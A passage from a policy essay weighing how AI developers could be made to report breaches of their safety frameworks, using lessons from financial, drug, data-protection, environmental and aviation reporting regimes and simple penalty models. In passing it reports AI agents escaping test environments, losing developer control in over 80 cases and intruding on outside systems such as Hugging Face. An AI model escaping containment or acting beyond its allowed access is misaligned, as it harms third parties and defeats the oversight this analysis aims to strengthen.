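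The government declined to raise the threshold, and its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) rejected a further review of whether to require reasonable grounds. Instead, the government exempted some low-value transactions from the need for permission. In January 2023 it raised the limit for operating a customer's account from £250 to £1,000, and it later let all regulated firms pay out property worth less than £1,000 when ending a customer relationship. It also agreed that investigators are best placed to sort the reports, since a firm may not know all the facts about the underlying crime.

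### Why do drug companies send uninformative reports?

Drug companies running clinical trials must quickly tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about reactions that are serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of these expedited reports a year, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*.

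FDA staff audited a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them (14%) informative. The rest were uninformative or didn't meet the agency's criteria for submission, according to RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*. If the sample is typical of the earlier years, about ten of the roughly 70 reports the office received each working day were useful.

Allowing for the small sample, the true share of informative reports is probably between 9% and 20%. The audit may not apply as well to other kinds of medicine, because cancer patients are often very ill and many suffer serious events unrelated to the drug. The FDA's reviewers also decided which reports counted as informative, and a report that looks useless alone might later form part of a pattern.

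Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, said that the volume of reports had made real warnings much harder to detect. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022), a question-and-answer session with the agency, one speaker complained that irrelevant reports waste everybody's time and said, "If you just report everything, you might miss something important." The speaker wanted companies to analyse events seriously before reporting them. A company that forwards every event may never work out whether its drug is dangerous.

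The FDA had already tried to fix this. A rule that took effect in March 2011 told companies to send an expedited report only if there was evidence to suggest that the drug had caused the event. The number of reports per trial drug rose slightly afterwards, and most companies didn't change their approach. The rule left them with the same incentive to over-report, since a company can face serious consequences for wrongly holding back a report but loses only a little time by sending a useless one.

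The FDA has since emphasised looking at events together, and OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting* describes guidance on when and how companies should do this. For example, a company might compare heart attack rates between patients who took the drug and those who didn't.

### How have regulators cut the number of reports?

Data protection authorities received many unnecessary notices soon after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection authority, said its staff were taking about 500 calls a week about breaches. In about a third of the calls, the organisation decided after talking to staff that it didn't need to report. This shows that a short conversation can resolve a doubtful case with little effort, though the calls came in the first few months of a new law and don't show how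 many unnecessary written notices the authority received.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. An organisation would have to notify the authority only if a breach is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and it would have 96 hours instead of 72. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the change, and the existing rule applies until they do.

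The SEC faced a similar problem when companies used Item 1.05 to announce cyber incidents they hadn't found to be material. Most of the companies in Debevoise's count identified no material impact in their first filing, although some of those incidents may have later proved material.

When the SEC's staff objected in May 2024, they suggested that companies instead announce such incidents under Item 8.01, a section of the same form for other events. Investors could then still read about an incident before the company had decided whether it was material, without mistaking it for a material one. A regulator can likewise keep urgent and routine reports in separate queues.

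Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found that its automatic reporting rules were producing reports of trivial breaches. In 2023 it exempted certain breaches that had affected only a few consumers, caused little loss and been corrected within 30 days. Firms can apply these tests without much argument, and they still have to report larger breaches or ones they have not corrected.

Most of these regulators responded by excluding less serious cases. The British exemptions depend on the value of the property, ASIC's on the number of people and the size of the loss, and the EU's proposal on the level of risk. The FDA's 2011 rule instead required better evidence that the drug was responsible, and it didn't reduce the number of reports. One failure doesn't prove that evidence requirements never work. But a firm can more easily check whether a payment was below £1,000 than judge whether its evidence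 of a drug's effect is good enough, so a value threshold gives it less reason to report just to be safe.

### Which cases do firms still fail to report?

Some firms can report too little even when others report too much. The international evaluators who criticised the quality of British reports also complained of a "low level of reporting in many sectors". In the United States, financial firms file millions of reports a year, yet TD Bank failed to report suspicious transactions. This was among the failures for which it received nearly all of the over $1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed in the 2025 fiscal year.

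Firms have been even slower to report their own failings. Bank of Scotland took about 26 months to fully disclose its suspicions about its Reading team, and Australia's major banks took more than four years on average to identify a significant breach. A bank that reports its own failings risks a fine, compensation claims and bad publicity, whereas reporting a customer does it little harm.

Excessive reporting is much easier to measure than underreporting. A regulator can review 160 reports and count the useless ones, but it has no record of the cases that firms never reported. It usually learns of those years later, from a court case, a journalist or a whistleblower. Officials who judge a system by the reports they receive will therefore tend to conclude that firms report too much, even if underreporting is the greater danger.

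The incidents of 2026 mostly suggest that developers report too little. OpenAI later admitted losing control of its agents in more than 80 cases, only a few of which it had published, and Anthropic took about four months to disclose the lapse in its contractors' filters. Developers had no duty to report most of these cases, so the cases show how developers behave when reporting is voluntary. A strict law with large penalties could lead them to report too much.

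### Would AI developers overwhelm a regulator?

Leading AI developers are too few to file nearly as many reports as banks do. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025, while about 335,000 financial institutions and others file reports with FinCEN. If each of the twelve reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number OpenAI admitted to, a regulator would receive 960 reports a year, or about four every working day.

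Even 960 reports a year could be too many for a small office. Suppose each report takes an analyst two working days to understand and check, and an analyst works 220 days a year. The office would need about nine analysts to keep up. A new state office with only three would take almost three years to get through one year's reports. California sends its reports to an emergency management office, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes and may have few people who can interpret a language model's logs.

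Automated monitoring could greatly increase the number of reports. When Anthropic had a model search its contractors' 133 million exchanges, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff sorted and checked these and found at most a handful that might have had harmful uses. A regulator would have received 1,197 reports from this one search if every flag had required one, but at most a handful if the duty to report had begun only after staff checked the transcripts.

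At that rate, a service handling a billion exchanges a day would produce about 9,000 flags daily. The real figure could be lower, because Anthropic's contractors tested for dangerous answers more often than ordinary customers would. But no state office could read even 900 a day. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had a similar problem and filed only about one report for every 25 alerts they reviewed.

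Breaches of a safety framework are rarer than flags because a framework contains a limited number of promises. A developer can miss a particular evaluation only once for each model. But it can repeatedly break a promise that applies to every action by an AI agent. If a company promised human approval for certain actions and its approval software failed for an hour, it might break the promise thousands of times. A regulator would want one report about the failed software rather than thousands about individual actions.

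Takáts's model also fits developers less well than it fits banks. A bank in the model can tell the state only that a transaction is suspicious, but a developer can attach its test results and explain how serious it thinks the breach is. The model also assumes that the bank's information can't be verified later, whereas a regulator with access to a developer's logs could check what the developer knew and when.

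In the model, the cost of a report is mostly paperwork, so even a modest risk of a fine can make reporting worthwhile. But a developer that admits to breaking its framework in California gives the state evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million. In Takáts's terms, *c*, the cost of reporting, is large, and developers are more likely to report too little than too much. Admitting a trivial breach costs much less, however. A developer might therefore report dozens of late forms and brief outages, which would make it look cooperative, while staying silent about the one failure that could bring a lawsuit.

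Supporters of a narrow rule can argue that a few experts must judge technical reports that could concern a mass-casualty risk, and that their time is the system's scarcest resource. A hundred harmless reports could delay their response to one that needed an answer that day. A broad rule could also move a developer's engineers from fixing failures to documenting them. Lawmakers cannot count on reducing the number of reports by narrowing the rule later, since drug companies kept sending uninformative reports for years after the FDA told them to stop.

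Supporters of a broad rule can reply that a regulator can hire more staff or set reports aside, but can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. With only a dozen developers, officials can call each one and explain which reports they don't need, as the British data protection authority did with thousands of callers. Officials can also compare lapses across companies, which no single developer can do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend providing ways to change thresholds over time, so a state could start with a broad rule and exclude types of breach that turn out not to matter.

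The two sides disagree partly about whether a regulator can narrow a broad rule once companies are used to it. The British and Australian regulators narrowed theirs with specific exemptions based on value, loss and the number of people affected, whereas the FDA relied on companies to change how they judged their evidence. An AI regulator could exempt evaluations that finish less than a week late and find no new danger. Exempting breaches that are "unlikely to matter" would be harder, because a developer worried about penalties would probably keep reporting them.

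## How can regulators get firms to report breaches they would rather not find?

If a developer has to report only the breaches it knows about, it can avoid reporting others by not looking for them. It can put off an audit of its access controls, keep fewer logs, or leave a worrying test result unexamined. A duty to report breaches of its own framework also gives the developer a reason to promise less, or to word its promises as loosely as xAI does.

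Regulators have tried lower penalties for firms that come forward, and reporting deadlines that run from when a firm should have known of a problem. They also rely on people the firm doesn't control, such as auditors and whistleblowers. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lower penalties, firms mostly reported paperwork failures, so lower penalties alone probably won't get firms to report the breaches that matter most.

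### How large should the discount be?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should penalize a firm that reports its own breach. In their model, a firm that breaks a rule and stays silent faces an examination with probability *p* and pays a penalty *s* if caught, so it pays *ps* on average. The regulator offers a smaller, certain penalty *r* to firms that report. A firm will report if *r* is no more than *ps*, so the regulator should set *r* equal to *ps* or slightly below it.

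Suppose a regulator examines a random 10% of the safety commitments that nobody has reported broken, and the penalty is $1 million for each breach it finds. A developer that doesn't report a breach pays $100,000 on average, so it will report the breach if the penalty for doing so is $99,000.

| | No discount for reporting | $99,000 penalty for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the regulator learns of | About 3 | 30 |
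| Examinations it carries out | 10 | 7 |
| Total penalties | About $3 million | $2.97 million |

The discount is about 90%, but it barely weakens deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to break a promise weighs the gain against about $100,000 in either case.

The offer works only if the regulator keeps examining firms that don't report. If *p* fell to zero, firms that stayed silent would never be penalized, so none would report and pay even a reduced penalty. Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should shrink as evidence against the firm builds up. A developer should get a large reduction if it reports an intrusion before anyone suspects one, and a small reduction if it comes forward after the victim has gone public.

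The model also supports leaving out trivial breaches. The regulator has to pay to process every report, but without reporting it would have examined only some of the firms. If *p* is the chance of examination, an examination costs *c*, and a report costs *d* to process, reporting saves money only if *pc* is greater than *(1 − p)d*. With a 10% chance of examination, an examination has to cost more than nine times as much as processing a report. An inquiry into missing biological-weapons tests would easily cost that much, but a check on whether someone filed a form late might not.

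### Which assumptions fail for AI developers?

Firms in Kaplow and Shavell's model know what they have done. AI developers often don't, and finding out costs money.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its controls has lapsed, and checking would cost $15,000. If it doesn't check, and an unreported lapse has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, its expected penalty is 30% × 10% × $1 million, or $30,000. If it checks and reports any lapse it finds, it expects to pay about the same in penalties, plus the $15,000. Not checking therefore costs less unless the regulator cuts the penalty for reporting below $50,000. But with a penalty that low, a developer that could gain $60,000 by breaking a commitment would do so deliberately and report itself. The calculation leaves out the developer's own wish to fix the lapse, which is probably strong if someone could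 steal its model weights and weaker if it has merely skipped a test.

Without a discount on the fine, searching is riskier still because it creates records and witnesses. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe how a firm that audits itself may be handing evidence to a disgruntled employee or a future opponent in court. If the fine were $1 million and finding the lapse raised the chance of detection from 10% to 40%, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $400,000. In earlier work they proposed cutting the fine to the extent that the firm's own audit helped the regulator catch the lapse. In this example, the regulator would cut the fine to $250,000, which brings the expected penalty back to $100,000. The firm then loses only the cost of the search, even if it doesn't disclose what it finds.

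The model also allows penalties as large as the offender's entire wealth. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, and releasing an AI model three weeks early may be worth far more than that to a large developer. A discount on the penalty could persuade such a developer to report the breach, but the penalty wouldn't have prevented it.

Examiners can also miss breaches. If they miss half of those they look for, a firm that stays silent pays only $50,000 on average, and the penalty for reporting has to fall by half as well. A state office short of experts might miss more than half.

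The regulator controls only some of the costs of reporting a breach. Suppose disclosure would bring $500,000 of lawsuits and lost business, and a developer caught staying silent would lose $1.5 million in total. A silent developer with a 10% chance of being caught expects to lose $150,000, while one that reports loses $500,000 even if the regulator doesn't fine it. Reporting would save the developer money only if the chance of detection exceeded one in three. The regulator could change this by keeping reports confidential or getting better at finding breaches itself.

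Reducing penalties for firms that report themselves does not solve the problem of vague promises, because the model assumes that the state defines the offence, while AI developers write their own commitments. Lawmakers could require frameworks to specify which tests the developer will run, by when, and who may approve an exception. They could also require developers to report serious failures in safeguards, whether or not they had promised those safeguards, as British financial firms must report failures in their systems and controls. This second duty is harder for developers to escape by rewording their frameworks, although they could still avoid it by having few safeguards.

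### What happened when the EPA offered a discount?

In the 1990s several American companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal pollution. They told regulators and received large fines. The EPA responded with *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually known as its Audit Policy.

An EPA fine has one part that takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule and another, the "gravity" component, that punishes the firm. Under the policy, a firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing pays no gravity component if it promptly discloses the violation, corrects it within 60 days, prevents a repeat and cooperates. A firm that finds the violation in some other way can get 75% off the gravity component. The EPA also commits not to recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that meets its conditions. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify,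 and according to the EPA, neither do breaches of existing orders.

The first version of the policy gave firms 10 days to disclose. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* reports that 53 of the first 274 disclosures, nearly a fifth, came late, and in 2000 the EPA extended the deadline to 21 days. The late disclosures suggest that a very short deadline for a safe harbour can exclude firms acting in good faith.

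Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found through its ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one case the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

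The structure of the discount may explain some of this. A firm that reports avoids the gravity component of the fine but still has to give up its gains. If the gravity component is a fraction *x* of the fine and the firm's chance of being caught is *p*, reporting pays only if *x* is greater than *1 − p*. GTE's gravity component was 98% of the fine, so reporting was worthwhile if the company thought it had more than a 2% chance of being caught. For a factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing pollution controls, the gravity component might be only half the fine, and reporting would be worthwhile only if the factory thought it had more than a 50% chance of being caught.

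Lawmakers regulating AI would face the same difficulty. If they let a developer keep what it gains by breaking its framework, it can do so for profit and then report the breach. But if they take the gain away, the developers with the most profitable breaches have the least reason to report them.

The data are also consistent with several other explanations. Paperwork failures are probably easier to find, and admitting to actual pollution may invite private lawsuits. Firms may also have confessed to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm, which must have kept out some grave cases too, so comparing it with ordinary enforcement makes it look somewhat worse than it was.

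### Did the firms that confessed behave better afterwards?

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, matching 688 that had disclosed violations with others that hadn't. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Where the researchers had data on accidental releases of toxic chemicals, the number of releases fell by 20% after disclosure relative to the matched facilities. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17%.

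The improvement came from facilities that already had clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, whereas facilities with recent violations showed a 7% fall that could easily have been due to chance. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, because they reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records. The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that firms complied better after disclosing.

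Matching can't fully rule out that something other than the policy, such as a new manager who cares about pollution, led firms both to disclose old violations and to prevent new accidents. An earlier draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), found that firms mostly reported themselves after inspections or prosecutions had made them worry about being caught, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

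Waiving penalties entirely for firms that report their own breaches may backfire. A research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) describes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties lowered both pollution and inspections, while full immunity generally raised both. An AI safe harbour based on this evidence would reduce, but not abolish, the penalty for breaches that developers report promptly, and would relax supervision only for developers with good records.

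### How do pilots get protection?

Aviation instead offers confidentiality to individuals who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can use it to report such events, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns.

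The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees not to fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation that they reported to NASA within ten days of when it happened, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or events showing that the pilot isn't competent to fly. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation that it discovers by other means.

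This arrangement suits near misses at AI companies. An engineer could report that an agent had almost escaped from a test environment, and other developers could check their own environments without knowing whose agent it was. But there are only about a dozen leading developers, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. The arrangement is also less useful for a breach that needs action, because a regulator can't make a company protect its model weights without knowing which company left them unprotected.

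### When should a firm have known?

A lawmaker can also prevent a firm's ignorance from postponing the deadline. Under the Audit Policy, as the EPA now applies it, the 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation has occurred or may have. As under the FDA's rule for medical devices, any employee's knowledge counts, but the period still doesn't start until one of these people has the facts.

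A stricter rule would start the reporting period when a reasonably careful firm would have found the facts. In the invented case of the missed evaluation, a simple checklist would have revealed the gap when the developer released the model, three weeks before an employee noticed it, so a 15-day period would have ended before the employee noticed. For the lapsed control, the start date depends on how often a careful developer would check its approval software. A daily check would have found the fault almost immediately, while a monthly one might not have found it any sooner than the real audit did.

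It can be hard to judge whether a firm should have found a breach sooner. Anthropic's search in July, for example, missed the company's January intrusion. A regulator could argue that a careful search would have found it then. Anthropic could reply that the search was reasonable and that its own later work corrected the mistake.

Strict rules of this kind can discourage reporting, because a developer that finds an old breach may learn that its report is already late and that reporting means admitting to two violations. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the discount to any developer that reports soon after it actually finds the breach, and by imposing a separate penalty for inadequate monitoring. Neither measure helps if nobody ever finds the breach, because regulators can apply a "should have known" standard only after someone has discovered it.

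### Who else could find the breach?

Employees are the people most likely to know when a developer has skipped a safety step it committed to. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Because the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, a protected employee can tell the Attorney General about a harmless breach that the developer has no duty to report.

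The employee who found no test results in the missed-evaluation case would probably have this protection. An ordinary software engineer who noticed the lapsed approval step might not, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. Contractors have weaker protection, which matters because some of Anthropic's worst lapses occurred on platforms that contractors used.

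Protecting employees who report breaches also gives the developer more reason to report them itself. If protection raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty for staying silent would triple. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that reporting schemes for employees are rarer than those for companies and don't deal systematically with the company's own penalty. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer can still claim the discount after an employee has reported first. Allowing it would weaken the developer's incentive to report before its staff do, but refusing it might make managers more hostile to staff who raise concerns.

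Independent auditors of the kind Illinois will require can look for breaches without waiting for someone to complain. By comparing a company's framework with its test records, they could notice a missing evaluation that no employee had thought about. They can also check whether the company has a working system for finding breaches, and point out commitments too vague to audit. But they come once a year and may miss a lapse that nobody logged.

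Outside evaluators embedded in a company, with continuing access to its models and records, could notice problems much sooner. An evaluator watching OpenAI's tests in May might have asked about the irregular activity before the attack on Hugging Face. How useful embedded evaluators are depends on what they may see and whom they may tell. METR and Redwood Research accepted terms that put OpenAI's safeguards off limits, and an embedded evaluator bound by similar terms would miss the breaches that most need reporting.

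Embedded evaluators would also need the right to go to the regulator without the company's consent, and someone there would need the power to act on their reports. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no public evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on its findings. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may become sympathetic to it, so a regulator might rotate them or pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

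Victims can report intrusions that the developer has overlooked, as Hugging Face did, but some don't notice an intrusion, and none can report a skipped test. A victim that notices an intrusion may not know whose model was responsible. After the victim reports it, a regulator could ask every large developer to search its logs for traffic to the affected systems. This would be manageable because there are so few large developers, and the regulator could punish a false denial as a clear violation.

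### Would reporting force a company to incriminate itself?

A developer that admits a breach may be supplying evidence for a fine. In the United States, a company can't refuse to report on that ground, because only individuals can claim the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Kaplow and Shavell point out that American law already requires firms to report product safety violations and releases of hazardous substances. EU law gives companies somewhat more protection. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but couldn't make a company admit an infringement.

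Regulators could largely satisfy both systems by asking what happened without asking whether it was illegal. A developer could then report that nobody had run the promised tests and still argue that an exemption applied. The engineer who skipped them has personal rights that the company lacks, so the first notice could identify the people involved by role instead of by name.

Companies also worry about legal privilege, which keeps their communications with lawyers confidential. Pfaff and Sanchirico list 25 American states that, by August 2001, had gone further and given firms some right to keep environmental audit documents out of court. Supporters thought firms would otherwise stop auditing. The EPA considered the broader laws excessive and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them.

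An AI reporting rule can leave ordinary legal privilege unchanged. Privilege protects what a developer tells its lawyers, but telling a lawyer a fact doesn't make the fact itself privileged. If a developer missed an evaluation and its lawyers disagreed about it, their disagreement could stay private while the company reported the missing tests. The EPA takes a similar approach to audits. According to *Looking for Trouble?*, an industry guide from NMFRC, the agency doesn't routinely request audit reports as a basis for enforcement, though it may seek information if it has independent evidence of a violation.

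### Could reports leak, or make staff less candid?

A report about an unrepaired weakness in the protection of model weights would help a thief, and it might reach the press. The EPA used to withhold unresolved disclosures, but National Law Review reports that when the agency moved to an electronic system, it began to presume that it should release them on request. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* adds that confidential business information remains protected and that firms must submit it separately.

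AI regulators would have good reason to keep security details secret by default, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but hackers could still steal them. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it may be better to send cybersecurity and biosecurity information to agencies in those fields than to a single general office. A developer could tell the general office that its approval step had failed, and give the technical details only to a cybersecurity agency able to protect them. The public could receive a count of breaches by type and severity.

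Kolt and colleagues also propose sharing what developers report about risks and safeguards only with other developers that report. This would give a company something to gain from reporting besides a smaller fine, but it wouldn't help much with an embarrassing breach from which competitors could learn little.

Loss of candour is harder to prevent. Engineers who expect a regulator to read their messages may discuss problems by telephone, or describe a failed control as an "anomaly". Investigators and colleagues trying to fix the fault would both have worse records. Limiting the mandatory report to facts would leave staff freer to speculate in internal discussions. Protecting staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes, as the FAA does for pilots, would give them less reason to hide those mistakes. But a regulator that suspects a developer of concealing a breach will still want to read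 the developer's internal messages, and no company can promise its staff that their messages will never be read.

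## Should AI developers report on suspicion or on a schedule?

A developer should report a breach as soon as it suspects one if an early warning could still prevent serious harm, as when protection for model weights fails. Other breaches, such as an evaluation that finished late and found nothing, should be reported on a schedule. California's government now wants developers to report any loss of control within 48 hours. Such a rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but the state would still learn of most broken commitments only through outside evaluators.

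### The case for reporting on suspicion

Harm can spread while a developer investigates. In the invented case of the crossed threshold, customers keep using a model without the promised safeguards until day 40. Stolen weights are worse, since a thief can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. In the lapsed-control case, a notice on day 1 would let a security agency start looking for the weights, even though it wouldn't establish whether anyone had taken them.

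Other developers may have the same flaw. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find three intrusions by its own models within three days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. These companies knew where to look in their own records once they learned that a supposedly sealed environment had leaked, so they didn't need a full explanation from OpenAI.

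A developer also controls the pace of its own inquiry. If it has to report only confirmed findings, it can delay a report by assigning two investigators instead of ten or asking for another round of tests. SB 53 leaves similar room for delay because it doesn't define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define "discover" themselves, along with other undefined terms that start a deadline. The advice is sensible, but it lets each company influence when its 15 days begin. Under a suspicion rule, the deadline starts before the investigation does, so the developer can't postpone it by investigating slowly.

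### The case for reporting on a schedule

Early reports are often wrong about causes. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its July explanation of the intrusions, so a quarterly report sent in mid-October would have contained only the corrected version. A regulator that relied on the July explanation might have focused on network settings and paid too little attention to the models' recklessness.

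Some problems are visible only in the totals. Many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to might look trivial alone. The total is more informative, especially if the developer also reports the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 runs would be alarming, whereas 80 in ten million would mean that containment nearly always held. A developer can easily include the number of runs in a periodic report, but is unlikely to include it in 80 separate notices.

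By the end of a quarter, a developer will also have ruled out many false alarms, as Anthropic did when its staff checked the flagged contractor transcripts. Reading the results after that work saves a regulator a lot of time.

The volume of cases matters more as AI use grows. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that a separate OECD count reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. These counts suggest how much a regulator would have to read if a law required urgent reports of AI incidents in general. They cover many kinds of AI failure and misuse, so they don't measure breaches of safety frameworks.

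Urgent reports can also take staff away from the emergency. The engineers who best understand a failed control are usually the ones who have to restore it. Writing a short notice may take them only an hour, but answering the regulator's questions about it could take days. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting its early questions to those that affect what it or others should do immediately.

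### How does each rule handle the other's best example?

If developers only had to report quarterly, within 15 days of the quarter's end, OpenAI would have had until 15 October to report the Hugging Face attack, 86 days after it actually announced its role. Anthropic might have continued running hacking exercises in a leaky environment for much of that time. Hugging Face's own announcement might eventually have prompted Anthropic to check, but it hadn't in the five days before OpenAI's. The report covering the irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May would have been due on 15 July, after the attack had ended.

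A rule that requires reporting on suspicion does better here, but only if the recipient warns other developers. OpenAI announced its role publicly. If it had instead sent a confidential notice to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic would have learned nothing unless the office had passed the warning on.

The 80 losses of control are a harder case for a suspicion rule. The state would have received a notice for each one and could have counted them without a subpoena. But if each notice took an analyst two working days, all 80 would have taken one person 160 days, most of a working year. OpenAI and the state disagree about how severe the incidents were, but many of the notices could probably have waited for a quarterly summary.

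Automated flags are less of a problem, because a drafter can require that a person has first looked at the evidence and found no innocent explanation.

Scheduled reports come too late when someone could have acted on an earlier warning. Reporting on suspicion avoids that delay, but it wastes effort if nobody can act on the report. A good rule therefore has to be based on what an early notice would achieve as well as how sure the developer is that a breach occurred.

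### When is an early report worth its cost?

An early report is worthwhile if

*p × H > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the breach is real and serious. *H* is the harm that a notice now would avert if it is, compared with waiting for the next scheduled report. *C* is the extra cost of reporting now, including the regulator's attention. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the threshold probability, *t*, above which the developer should report:

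*t = C / H*

*H* can be small even if the breach is a disaster. For example, if a thief has already published a model's weights, a notice may no longer avert much harm.

To see how the threshold moves, suppose an early notice costs the developer $15,000 in staff time and the regulator $5,000. If the regulator has analysts free, *C* is $20,000. If every analyst is busy, reading the new notice delays an older one. If such a delay causes $480,000 of avoidable harm on average, *C* rises to $500,000. If there is an even chance of a delay, *C* is $20,000 plus half of $480,000, or $260,000.

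| Harm that early notice would avert | Threshold if analysts are free | Threshold if a delay is as likely as not | Threshold if all analysts are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 26% | 50% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| $100 million | 0.02% | 0.26% | 0.5% |

The threshold falls to a tenth when the stakes are ten times higher and rises 25-fold when the regulator goes from idle to fully occupied. Takáts's model shows how penalties can push banks into sending too many reports, and this table shows the effect of that excess. A developer with a 10% suspicion about a $1 million harm should report it to a regulator with free analysts but not to an overloaded one.

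A law can't sensibly require developers to check how busy the regulator is before each report, so lawmakers have to either choose a threshold for the workload they expect or hire enough analysts to keep the regulator in the first column. With these numbers, an analyst who cost $200,000 a year would be worth hiring if she prevented one delay.

The threshold also depends on the regulator's powers. If the regulator only files the reports it receives, an early report averts no harm, so *H* is zero and the report isn't worth sending. If the regulator can warn other developers or order a model shut down, *H* rises and the threshold falls.

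In the lapsed-control case, suppose there is a 1% chance on day 1 that someone copied the weights, and that early notice would avert $100 million of harm if they did. That probability is above all three thresholds in the bottom row, so the developer should report immediately, even if the regulator is overloaded.

The missed evaluation is a closer call. Suppose that on day 1 there is an 80% chance that nobody ran the tests and, given the earlier version's test results, a one-in-a-thousand chance that an untested model is dangerous. The probability of a real and serious breach is then 0.08%. If early notice would again avert $100 million of harm, the developer should report immediately if the regulator has analysts available, but later if they are busy.

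#### How long should the developer check first?

Sometimes a quick check will settle the matter. Waiting for the result causes harm only if the breach is real, and saves the cost of a report only if it isn't. If the check takes *n* days and each day of delay adds *h* of harm, the developer should report before checking if

*p × n × h > (1 − p) × C*

With a 10% suspicion, a one-day check and a $20,000 report, the developer should check first unless the day's delay would cause more than $180,000 of harm. In the crossed-threshold case, the first result implies a 67% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and the full tests take another 39 days. If crossing the threshold counts as a serious breach, the developer should report first if the delay causes more than about $250 of harm a day. Even if every analyst were busy, that figure would rise to only about $6,300 a day. These results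 favour a deadline of a few days, long enough for a quick check but not a long investigation.

#### Why developers shouldn't do this calculation themselves

Developers would often get a different answer if they counted only their own losses, because others would suffer much of the harm. In the lapsed-control case, early notice averts an expected $1 million of harm. If a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer, reporting saves it $100,000. If it expected disclosure to bring $500,000 in lawsuits and lost business, it would stay silent. Lawmakers can use the formula to decide which kinds of breach need urgent notice, but they shouldn't make it a test for developers to apply case by case.

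The formula can also justify too many reports. If someone claims that early notice could avert $1 trillion of harm, the probability threshold is one in two million even when every analyst is busy, and almost any odd log entry would meet it. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. A reporting rule therefore needs a minimum amount of evidence, however high the stakes, such as a specific fact that a careful employee has checked and can't explain.

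### Three breaches under four rules

The sample breaches show how much a regulator would learn under four possible rules:

- **Suspicion within 72 hours.** The developer reports every suspected breach within 72 hours of an employee noticing the first sign, and updates the regulator when the facts change.
- **Confirmed finding within 15 days.** The developer reports within 15 days of concluding that it broke its framework. As under SB 53, it needn't send updates.
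- **Quarterly report.** The developer reports all suspected and confirmed breaches 15 days after each quarter ends.
- **Tiered rule.** The developer gives notice within 72 hours of suspecting that a safeguard has failed or is missing, if the failure could allow severe harm were it to continue. It sends updates as under the first rule. Other suspected breaches go into a log, which the regulator receives every quarter and can inspect at any time. If the developer hasn't resolved a logged case within 30 days, it must report that case separately.

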